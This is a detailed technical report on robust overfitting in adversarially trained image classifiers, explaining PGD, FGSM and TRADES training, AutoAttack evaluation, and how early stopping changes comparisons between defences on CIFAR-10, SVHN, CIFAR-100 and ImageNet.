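# Robust overfitting: why adversarially trained networks lose robustness when training continues

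## Adversarial training and how its success is measured

Robust overfitting occurs in neural networks trained to withstand tampered inputs. After a certain point in training, the network's error on attacked test images rises while its error on attacked training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described the effect on several image datasets and named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It was surprising because practitioners usually trained deep networks for as long as they could. It also affected adversarial training, one of the few defences that attackers had not broken.

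### Small changes that fool a classifier

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small allowed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the alteration δ and its maximum allowed size ε, the perturbation radius. Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

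Most experiments on robust overfitting use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the attacker may shift every value in the image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A common ℓ2 radius on the same images is 128/255, or about 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times this ℓ2 limit. An error rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and radius.

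A classifier with two inputs illustrates what the attacker does. It computes the score w·x with weights w = (2, −1) and answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The point x = (0.5, 0.2) has the true label +1 and a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because the label is +1, this score is also the point's margin, which measures how far the score is on the correct side of zero.

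An ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate independently by up to ε. Lowering the first coordinate by ε reduces the classifier's margin by 2ε, and raising the second by ε reduces it by another ε. The largest possible reduction is therefore 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. With ε = 0.1, the margin falls to 0.5 and the classifier is still correct. With ε = 0.3, the attacker can reach (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.1, so the classifier fails even though it classifies the clean point correctly. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.8/3, about 0.27. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most ε × √5, about 0.67, which leaves 0.13.

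Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why images are so vulnerable. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an attacker who changes each input by at most ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even when ε stays the same. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits attacked at ε = 0.25.

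### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the total loss on the training examples small, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(fθ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here fθ is the network, xᵢ a training image and yᵢ its label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective the standard way to think about the problem. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. In the linear example, the inner problem has an exact answer, the margin minus ε‖w‖₁. There is no such formula for a deep network, so training relies on a search.

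The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It starts from a random perturbation inside the limit and repeats two operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, keep only the sign of each entry, and add α times that sign to δ.
2. Cut every entry of δ that now exceeds ε back to ε, and every entry below −ε back to −ε.

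The second operation is the projection. Suppose the radius is 8/255, the step α is 2/255 and one entry of δ is 7/255. If the gradient there is positive, the step raises the entry to 9/255 and the projection returns it to 8/255. An entry that starts at zero and whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the boundary in four steps. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of this size. That is enough even for an entry that has to cross the whole interval from −8/255 to 8/255, which takes eight steps, and it leaves most entries with spare steps to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

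Once the attack has finished, the training algorithm treats the perturbed images as fixed inputs and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner problem is solved exactly and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiment, observing that the adversarial training loss fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as training on clean images, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

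### Two variants: FGSM training and TRADES

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-length step to produce the attacked image x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ). For a linear classifier, this is the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, trained a network on an equal mixture of clean loss and FGSM loss. Its error on FGSM-attacked digits was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack.

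A sudden collapse of this kind during single-step training is called catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting because it shows up on the training images when the network faces a stronger attack, whereas robust overfitting shows up under the same attack used in training, and only on images the network has not seen. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) notes that researchers usually treat the two as distinct, but traces both to excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

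TRADES, the other variant that recurs in this literature, starts from a decomposition. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the share of inputs that the network already gets wrong and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their training loss has one term for each part:

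ℓ(fθ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(fθ(x), fθ(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, without using the correct label. The weight 1/λ controls how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, error under PGD fell from 73.5% to 49.4%, while error on clean images rose from 8.7% to 18.3%. A method can thus lower its robust error by allowing more clean error, so comparisons between methods need both numbers.

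### What a measured robust error can establish

Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that a network misclassifies. Robust error is the share for which at least one perturbation within the limit causes a mistake. Researchers estimate robust error by running a particular attack and counting its successes. Each success is a real adversarial example, but the attack may miss other perturbations that work, so the error measured with PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error.

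The lower bound an attack gives on robust error can be loose. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of 12.7% and measured a robust error of 43.9% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 54.2% under twenty-step PGD. The bound can stay loose even when adding steps barely changes it. The main TRADES network had a robust error of 43.4% under 20 steps and 43.6% under 1,000, but a more varied set of attacks later raised the figure to 46.9%.

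Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They identified two reasons why PGD misses adversarial examples, its fixed step size and its use of the standard cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero when the network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, so rounding can erase it and leave the attack with no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing the network's outputs by a constant made PGD far more successful, even though it changed none of the network's decisions.

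AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the fourth searches randomly, without gradients. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack found a higher robust error than originally published for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

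Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and its result is still only a lower bound on a network's true error under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, and invited attacks tailored to individual defences, especially where there were signs that the standard evaluation had been too lenient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise the attacked images almost perfectly, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's generalise poorly to larger ones. These objections affect whether a leaderboard score predicts security in practice, but they matter much less for robust overfitting, where the comparison is between two stages of the same training run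 under the same attack.

### Why long training looked safe

In ordinary deep learning, a network can reach zero training error and still improve on test data, although classical statistics would predict that such a close fit does harm. By 2020, practitioners knew from experience that it need not, and work on double descent supported them. In double descent, test error falls again as networks grow beyond the size needed to fit the training data. Practitioners commonly saved the best version of a network during training, but that version tended to be among the last.

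Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell throughout adversarial training, and concluded that training was producing "an increasingly robust classifier". The training loss alone could not support that conclusion, because it did not measure robustness on test images. Earlier, in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that error on attacked validation images, which were held out from training, kept changing after error on clean validation images had levelled off. They used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop training.

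The plotted loss also dropped sharply when the learning rate was reduced. The learning rate is the number by which the training algorithm multiplies the gradient to get each weight update. Training usually starts with a high rate, which makes quick progress but keeps the weights from settling, and then lowers it on a schedule, a practice called learning-rate decay. In Rice and colleagues' main schedule, the rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). On CIFAR-10, robust test error starts to rise shortly after the first reduction.

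### A rise over time and a gap at one moment

Parts of the literature use "robust overfitting" for two different quantities. The first is the rise in robust test error during training while robust training error keeps falling. Its size is the robust test error of the final checkpoint (the network at the end of the run) minus that of the best checkpoint (the saved version with the lowest robust test error). The second is the robust generalisation gap, which is robust test error minus robust training error at a single checkpoint. This report uses "robust overfitting" only for the rise.

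The invented figures below, all robust errors in per cent, separate the two.

| Epoch | Network A: training | Network A: test | Network A: gap | Network B: training | Network B: test | Network B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 62 | 4 | 58 | 59 | 1 |
| 100 | 45 | 56 | 11 | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| 150 | 31 | 53 | 22 | 49 | 52 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 54 | 6 |

Network A ends with a gap of 32 points but no robust overfitting, because its test error never rises. Network B overfits by 3 points, from 51 to 54, although its gap stays small. The two measures are still related, because the gap must widen when test error rises while training error falls. After epoch 100, B's test error rises by 3 points and its training error falls by 2, so its gap widens by 5. However, a widening gap does not imply robust overfitting, since A's gap widens only because its training error falls faster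 than its test error.

A remedy can therefore shrink the gap without improving robustness on test images, for instance by making the network fit its training images less well. It can also remove the rise but leave a large gap. Keeping the epoch-100 version would lower B's robust test error by 3 points but raise A's by 4.

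## Robust test error rises late in training

Rice and colleagues tested for robust overfitting on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Robust test error rose in all eight cases, by amounts ranging from about one percentage point to more than thirty. They also found robust overfitting in CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM and TRADES. The evidence is strongest for the datasets of small images and weakest for ImageNet.

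### Networks, training settings and attacks

The default network in these experiments was a pre-activation ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network in which shortcut connections add each block's input to its output. For ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, because the published TRADES results came from that type of network. On ImageNet they used a ResNet-50.

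They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every batch of images, using batches of 128. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch contains 391 updates and a run of 200 epochs about 78,000. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, had a strength of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate started at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 0.01 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. It then followed the main schedule, with its two tenfold reductions.

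The ℓ∞ attack on the three small-image datasets was the ten-step PGD already described. The ℓ2 attack also takes ten steps, but each one rescales the gradient to length 15/255 and adds it to δ. If δ is then longer than the radius of 128/255, the projection shrinks the whole vector to that length rather than clipping each entry separately, as in the ℓ∞ attack. Reaching the boundary from the centre takes nine of the ten steps, even in a constant direction.

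Rice and colleagues described their CIFAR-10 experiment as a replication of Mądry and colleagues' original. The number of epochs, the batch size and the two learning-rate decay points are the same, but two settings differ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used seven attack steps, while the replication used ten. *Bag of tricks for adversarial training* (2021) lists the original's weight decay as 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is weaker than the replication's. Neither difference is a likely cause of the rise, since stronger weight decay normally reduces overfitting.

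### How the rise was calculated

Rice and colleagues calculated the "final" robust error by averaging over the last five epochs. Subtracting the "best" error from this average overstates the rise, because the "best" error is the minimum of a fluctuating curve and would be below the average even if the curve had no upward trend.

The bias grows with the noise. In the main CIFAR-10 run, the final robust error had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across the last five epochs. If a flat curve fluctuated at random by that much, the lowest of 200 values would lie about 1.1 points below the average. The measured rise was 8.2 points, too large for noise of this size to explain. In a noisier run, where Rice and colleagues trained a network with additional unlabelled images, the rise measured the same way was 6.9 points, which they attributed mainly to fluctuation.

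The standard deviation is calculated over neighbouring epochs of one run, so it does not measure how much the result would vary between runs with different random starts.

### The CIFAR-10 curve

In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The share of test images that the network classified correctly under attack fell from 56.8% to 48.6%, a relative drop of about one seventh.

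The paper's code repository, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), contains epoch-by-epoch logs of this process. The figures below come from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different schedule, in which the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.008 after 100 epochs and training stopped after 150. Epoch numbers start at zero, and all errors are in per cent.

| Epoch | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap | Clean test error | Robust test loss |
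|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 0.1 | 25.9 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 1.5 | 19.7 | 1.27 |
| 105 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 4.5 | 18.4 | 1.23 |
| 120 | 37.8 | 48.2 | 10.4 | 16.2 | 1.30 |
| 135 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 1.41 |
| 149 | 34.2 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 1.44 |

Before the learning rate fell, the network was barely overfitting. Its robust training error had changed by only about one percentage point in the preceding fifty epochs, and its robust test error was usually close to the training error. At epoch 71, the network did slightly better on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

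One epoch at the lower learning rate of 0.008 reduced robust test error by five points, and five more epochs brought it to its minimum of 46.1%. Between epochs 105 and 149, robust training error fell by more than seven points while robust test error rose by four, so the gap between them widened by over eleven points. About two thirds of that widening came from the network fitting its training images better, and only the remaining third, the rise in test error, was robust overfitting.

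The last checkpoint happened to have fairly low robust test error compared with the ones just before it. Over the last five epochs, the error ranged from 50.1% to 52.2% and averaged 51.0%, so the rise was 4.9 points by the paper's definition.

The robust test loss worsened more than the robust test error. By the end of the run, the loss was slightly higher than before the learning rate fell, while the error was still about three percentage points lower. Cross-entropy loss rises as the network gives less probability to the correct class, so a few very confident mistakes can raise it a lot. The network was probably making its remaining mistakes with more confidence.

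In another log in *robust overfitting*, the same pattern appears forty epochs earlier. The learning rate fell to 0.01 after 60 epochs. Robust test error reached its minimum of 47.4% at epoch 64, then rose to an average of 50.8% over the last five of 110 epochs.

### Results on four datasets

The next table shows the results of PGD training on all four datasets. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The clean error in the "best" column comes from the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. The rise is in percentage points, and all other figures except the radii are percentages.

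| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 ± 0.15 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 ± 0.08 |
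| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 ± 0.22 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 ± 14.32 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 ± 6.80 |

The bias described above matters most for the smallest rise, 1.2 points on SVHN under ℓ2 attack. If the curve were flat with fluctuations of 0.27 points, selecting the lowest of 200 values would produce a difference of about 0.7. However, Rice and colleagues also reported that robust test error in this run began to increase after the ninth epoch. Random fluctuation around a constant level would not explain that increase, so the effect is probably real, though small.

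The SVHN results also show that robust overfitting does not need a sudden drop in the learning rate, because it began before the first scheduled drop. Rice and colleagues suggested that this was probably because the starting rate, 0.01, was already low enough for robust overfitting to set in. CIFAR-10 training reached that rate only after epoch 100.

On the three small-image datasets, robust test error rose more under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ radius allows much longer perturbations, so these results are evidence, though only weak evidence, that robust overfitting grows with the strength of the attack. The two CIFAR-10 runs used different networks, and the difference on CIFAR-100 was a single point. The experiments also used only one radius per norm on each dataset, whereas a proper test would vary the radius within one norm and keep everything else fixed.

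### Clean error often improves

In five of the eight runs, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. In the main CIFAR-10 run, clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone monitoring only that measure would have had no reason to stop training.

TRADES is based on splitting robust error into clean error and the share of images that the model classifies correctly until they are attacked. If an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, this share is robust error minus clean error. In the CIFAR-10 run, it grew from 29.3% to 38.0%. Robust error rose by slightly less than these 8.7 points because clean error fell.

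On CIFAR-100 under ℓ2 attack, by contrast, clean error rose by 2.4 points, which accounts for over 40% of the 5.7-point rise in robust error. Rice and colleagues wrote that clean accuracy deteriorated along with robust accuracy in the CIFAR-100 experiments, but their figures support this only for ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ attack, clean error fell from 47.3% to 45.9%.

Clean error accounted for most of the rise on ImageNet, contributing 13.5 of the 22.8 points under ℓ∞ attack and 23.1 of the 31.8 points under ℓ2 attack. The vulnerable share grew by about nine points in both runs, close to the CIFAR-10 figure. The ImageNet totals were therefore large mainly because the networks got worse at classification in general, not because the effect is much stronger on large images.

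### Why the ImageNet evidence is weaker

For their ImageNet experiments, Rice and colleagues continued training two networks that another research group had released. According to its logs, the ℓ2 network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. They could find no logs for the ℓ∞ network. They could tell from the saved file only that it had completed at least one epoch at 0.001, so readers cannot reconstruct its full schedule.

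The ℓ∞ network got gradually worse at a constant learning rate of 0.001, whereas the ℓ2 network hardly changed until Rice and colleagues lowered its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. The ℓ2 network's behavior fits the CIFAR-10 pattern better.

The ℓ∞ result is particularly noisy. Its final robust error had a standard deviation of 8.87 points, so the rise of 22.8 points is only about 2.6 standard deviations. Choosing the lowest point of such an erratic curve could produce much of that difference. The released network had a robust error of 66.4% before the additional training, and the 62.7% in the table is the lowest it reached afterwards. Measured from the released network, the error rose by 19.1 points. Rice and colleagues plotted ten-epoch averages because the raw curves were so irregular, and these averages are better evidence of a lasting deterioration than the difference in the table.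 The ℓ2 result is less doubtful because the error rose by 31.8 points with a standard deviation of only 1.16.

The ℓ2 radius is also inconsistent across the paper. It is 76/255 (about 0.3) in the tables, 128/255 (about 0.5) in the main text, and 3 in the appendix. The main table and the text still differ in the version that Rice and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

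A radius of 3 is the most plausible. The appendix describes an attack of seven steps, each 0.5 long. A single step of that length would overshoot a radius of 0.3 and almost exactly reach one of 0.5, whereas a radius of 3 takes six steps in the same direction to reach. The folder of ImageNet results in *robust overfitting* is also named "l2_eps_3". The discrepancy makes the error rates hard to compare with other ImageNet results. It matters less for the rise in robust test error, provided the attack stayed the same throughout the run.

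### FGSM training and catastrophic overfitting

Rice and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a version of FGSM, a single-step attack, that starts from a random perturbation. Robust test error still rose, which suggests that robust overfitting is not specific to multi-step attacks. The table compares these runs with the corresponding TRADES runs, in per cent.

| Training method | Norm | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
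|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 53.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| FGSM | ℓ2 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| TRADES | ℓ∞ | 45.0 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| TRADES | ℓ2 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 15.7 | 33.9 |

To obtain the ℓ∞ result for FGSM, they first had to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Their earlier work on FGSM training had recommended a step size of 10/255, but with the long schedule used here, that step size eventually caused the network to lose its robustness to PGD. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented the collapse.

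The shorter step makes the training attack weaker. The attack starts each entry of δ at a random value between −8/255 and 8/255, moves it in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to that range if necessary. On average, an entry ends about 6.9/255 in the loss-raising direction with the longer step and about 5.5/255 with the shorter one.

Running PGD on a batch of training images during FGSM training shows whether catastrophic overfitting has occurred. Suppose a network misclassifies 30% of the images under FGSM. If it misclassifies nearly all of them under PGD, it has adapted to the weak attack and has no general robustness. If PGD raises the error only to 35%, catastrophic overfitting has not occurred, but there could still be robust overfitting, which can be detected only on unseen images.

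This distinction matters for reading the FGSM curves because FGSM, the attack used in training, is weaker than the PGD attack used for testing. A rise in PGD test error could therefore be the start of a catastrophic collapse. Rice and colleagues judged that it was not, since the network in the ℓ∞ run overfitted without collapsing. PGD-trained networks provide clearer evidence because they are trained and tested with the same kind of attack, so a mismatch between a weak and a strong attack cannot explain the rise.

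### TRADES and a case without a rise

Robust test error also rises late in training with TRADES, which uses a different training loss. In the paper's table, the error of a TRADES-trained Wide ResNet under ℓ∞ attack rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training. The main text gives 44.1% for the best checkpoint, apparently measured with the slightly weaker attack in the TRADES code, but compares it with the same final 50.6%. The table's 5.6-point rise is therefore the safer estimate.

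The ℓ2 result for TRADES is weak evidence of robust overfitting, because a badly matched training configuration explains it at least as well. Zhang and colleagues had published no ℓ2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues reused the attack settings from their own PGD training. Even the best checkpoint had a robust error of 53.6%, almost twice the 28.4% of the PGD-trained network. As training continued, clean error rose by 18.2 points and robust error by only 4.6, so the gap between them, which is the share of images misclassified only under attack, shrank.

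The TRADES experiments with ℓ∞ attacks used four networks, combining two architectures with two training schedules. The shorter schedule, from the TRADES paper, lasts 100 epochs and reduces the learning rate after epochs 75 and 90. The longer one is the 200-epoch schedule from the PGD experiments. Three of the four networks clearly overfitted, but the robust test error of the ResNet-18 on the shorter schedule did not rise.

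Rice and colleagues suggested that this network avoided robust overfitting because training ended early and because a smaller network has less capacity to fit the training data. Neither condition was enough alone in these runs, because the Wide ResNet overfitted on the short schedule and the ResNet-18 overfitted on the long one.

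## Early stopping and the comparison of methods

Robust test error reaches its lowest point partway through training, so the simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from that point. Researchers were studying early stopping in neural networks by 1990, but it had become less common in deep learning, where longer training usually helped. Rice and colleagues found that it improved PGD training about as much as the best-known newer algorithm had appeared to, which cast doubt on how the field had been comparing methods.

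### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images as a validation set, and never update the weights on them.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD and record the network's robust error.
3. Save the network whenever this error reaches a new low.
4. At the end of the run, attack the test images using only the last network saved, and report that result.

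Despite its name, early stopping does not require training to end early, and a rule that halts training as soon as the validation error levels off can do so too soon. Such a rule would have stopped the ResNet-18 run described earlier on its long plateau, before the learning rate fell and robust error dropped by seven points.

Rice and colleagues tested the procedure on a ResNet-18, holding out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The checkpoint with the lowest validation error had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run, chosen using the test set. Attacking 1,000 extra images per epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed for training.

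A sample of 1,000 images gives a fairly rough estimate of robust error. The standard error of an error rate p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.6 percentage points for p = 0.469 and n = 1,000. A 95% interval would therefore extend about three points either way.

Choosing a checkpoint is easier than measuring its error, because every checkpoint is tested on the same validation images. An unusually hard sample raises all the errors together and leaves their order mostly unchanged. If two checkpoints have different outcomes on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference between them is about √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points if each had been tested on its own sample. A validation set of this size is usually enough to detect a rise of five to eight points, but not to reliably rank neighbouring epochs that differ by half a point. Picking the wrong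 neighbour makes little difference, which is consistent with the loss of only 0.2 points in this experiment. The validation error of the chosen checkpoint is still a poor number to publish, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

Selecting a checkpoint on the test set creates the same bias in the published result. Here the advantage was 0.2 points, about 20 of the 10,000 test images, and Rice and colleagues concluded that this selection did not noticeably overfit the test set. But they had only one such comparison, and they still urged others to use validation sets. Their main results, including the 43.2% for the Wide ResNet, come from checkpoints selected on the test set, so these are probably slightly optimistic.

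### TRADES and PGD at matched checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an error of 53.0%, so the new training loss seemed to reduce robust error by almost ten percentage points.

Training probably ended at very different stages for the two methods. The TRADES paper specifies 100 epochs, and its pseudocode repeats the updates until training converges, but the public code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first reduction in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that reduction had the lowest robust test error. They wrote that TRADES had relied on the checkpoint that did best on the test set. This is an inference, because the main text of the TRADES paper gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint, but stopping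 at epoch 76 has the same effect.

The table compares the methods at similar stages of training. All figures are robust test errors in per cent.

| Training method | Stopped early, TRADES attack | Stopped early, ten-step PGD | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES, published | 43.4 | – | – |
| TRADES, rerun | 44.1 | 45.0 | 50.6 |

Under the ten-step attack, TRADES at its best checkpoint beats PGD at the end of training by 6.4 points. PGD leads by 1.8 points when both methods stop early, and TRADES leads by 0.8 points when both train to the end. At the best checkpoints, PGD also has a lower clean error than TRADES, 13.9% compared with 15.9%, so its lead does not come from sacrificing clean accuracy.

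I would not read much into the 1.8 points.

Each error rate has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and Rice and colleagues trained with each method only once, so variation between runs could account for part of the difference. The results are better evidence that the methods perform equally well than that PGD is superior.

The errors differ between the two attack columns because the attacks have different settings. The TRADES evaluation takes 20 steps of 0.003 within a radius of 0.031, while Rice and colleagues' attack takes ten steps of 2/255, about 0.0078, within 8/255, about 0.0314. Rice and colleagues' steps add up to 0.078, enough to cross the allowed interval from one end to the other, whereas the TRADES steps add up to 0.060, just under the interval's width. The slightly larger radius also helps the attacker. Nobody measured these effects separately, but changing the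 attack raised both methods' errors by 0.9 points and so left their order unchanged.

Rice and colleagues described their 28-layer Wide ResNet as the same architecture that TRADES used, but Zhang and colleagues specified 34 layers. The extra depth would more likely help TRADES than hurt it, so this mismatch is unlikely to explain PGD's result.

Early stopping accounts for only part of the improvement over Mądry and colleagues' network. Under the TRADES attack, the error was 53.0% for that network and 42.3% for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped one, a difference of 10.7 points. Within their run, stopping early lowered the error by 8.2 points. The remaining 2.5 points or so must come from something else, such as the stronger training attack, the stronger weight decay or chance.

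### How far the claim about other methods was tested

Rice and colleagues claimed that early stopping could match the gains of "virtually all" recent improvements on PGD training. In support, they cited work on TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation, but of these they reran only TRADES. They also reran FGSM training, but that method is mainly meant to save computation.

They gave no error rates for the other three. The argument depends on TRADES having had the best published results. If early-stopped PGD matches TRADES, it also matches methods with worse published figures, provided that the datasets and attacks are comparable. This doesn't show how well those methods would do at their own best checkpoints, or whether adding them to early-stopped PGD would improve it. It would have been safer to claim only that early-stopped PGD matched the best published result on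 CIFAR-10.

Some of the published gains were doubtful for a different reason, which is that the methods may have been poorly evaluated. The paper that Rice and colleagues cited for logit pairing is titled *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, which suggests that weak evaluation had made the method look more robust than it was. Matrix estimation, which reconstructs images from partly deleted pixels, had a published robust error of 47.2% when combined with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured a robust error of 73.7% with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, far worse than the 56.0% they found for Mądry and colleagues' network. Their result casts doubt on matrix estimation's published gain even without a better choice of checkpoint for the PGD baseline.

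### The released networks under AutoAttack

In April 2020, Rice and colleagues announced that their early-stopped PGD network ranked fifth in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation on CIFAR-10, and first among defences that used no additional data. This was useful independent support because AutoAttack is much stronger than either attack in the original comparison.

In the version of the evaluation that Croce and Hein published later that year, the network had a robust error of 46.6%, compared with 46.9% for TRADES. The difference is smaller than the sampling error, and the evaluation used a slightly smaller radius for TRADES.

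The comparison probably also favoured PGD because its network was larger. Croce and Hein listed an originally reported error of 42% for Rice and colleagues' network. That is closer to the 41.8% error of Rice and colleagues' largest network, a Wide ResNet with 20 times the usual number of channels, than to the 43.2% error of their standard one, which has ten times the usual number. If the larger network's 1.4-point advantage carried over to AutoAttack, the standard one would have an error of about 48%, roughly a point worse than TRADES. PGD's small lead at matched checkpoints may therefore depend on the attack, but TRADES would still not regain the much larger advantage it originally seemed to have.

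The discrepancy was larger on CIFAR-100, where Rice and colleagues' network had an error of 81.1% under AutoAttack, compared with the reported 71.9%. This matters for early stopping because the checkpoint with the lowest error under PGD may not have the lowest error under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack after every epoch would require a lot of computation. Its three gradient-based attacks take up to 1,900 steps per image, compared with ten for the PGD attack, and its random search can add another 5,000 queries.

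### Best and final results in later papers

Later papers adopted Rice and colleagues' practice of reporting both the best and the final error. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes early stopping on a validation set as "a default option" and reports the difference between the best and last checkpoints. In its CIFAR-10 runs without generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 86 or 88 of 400, so reporting only the final results would have understated the robustness the networks reached.

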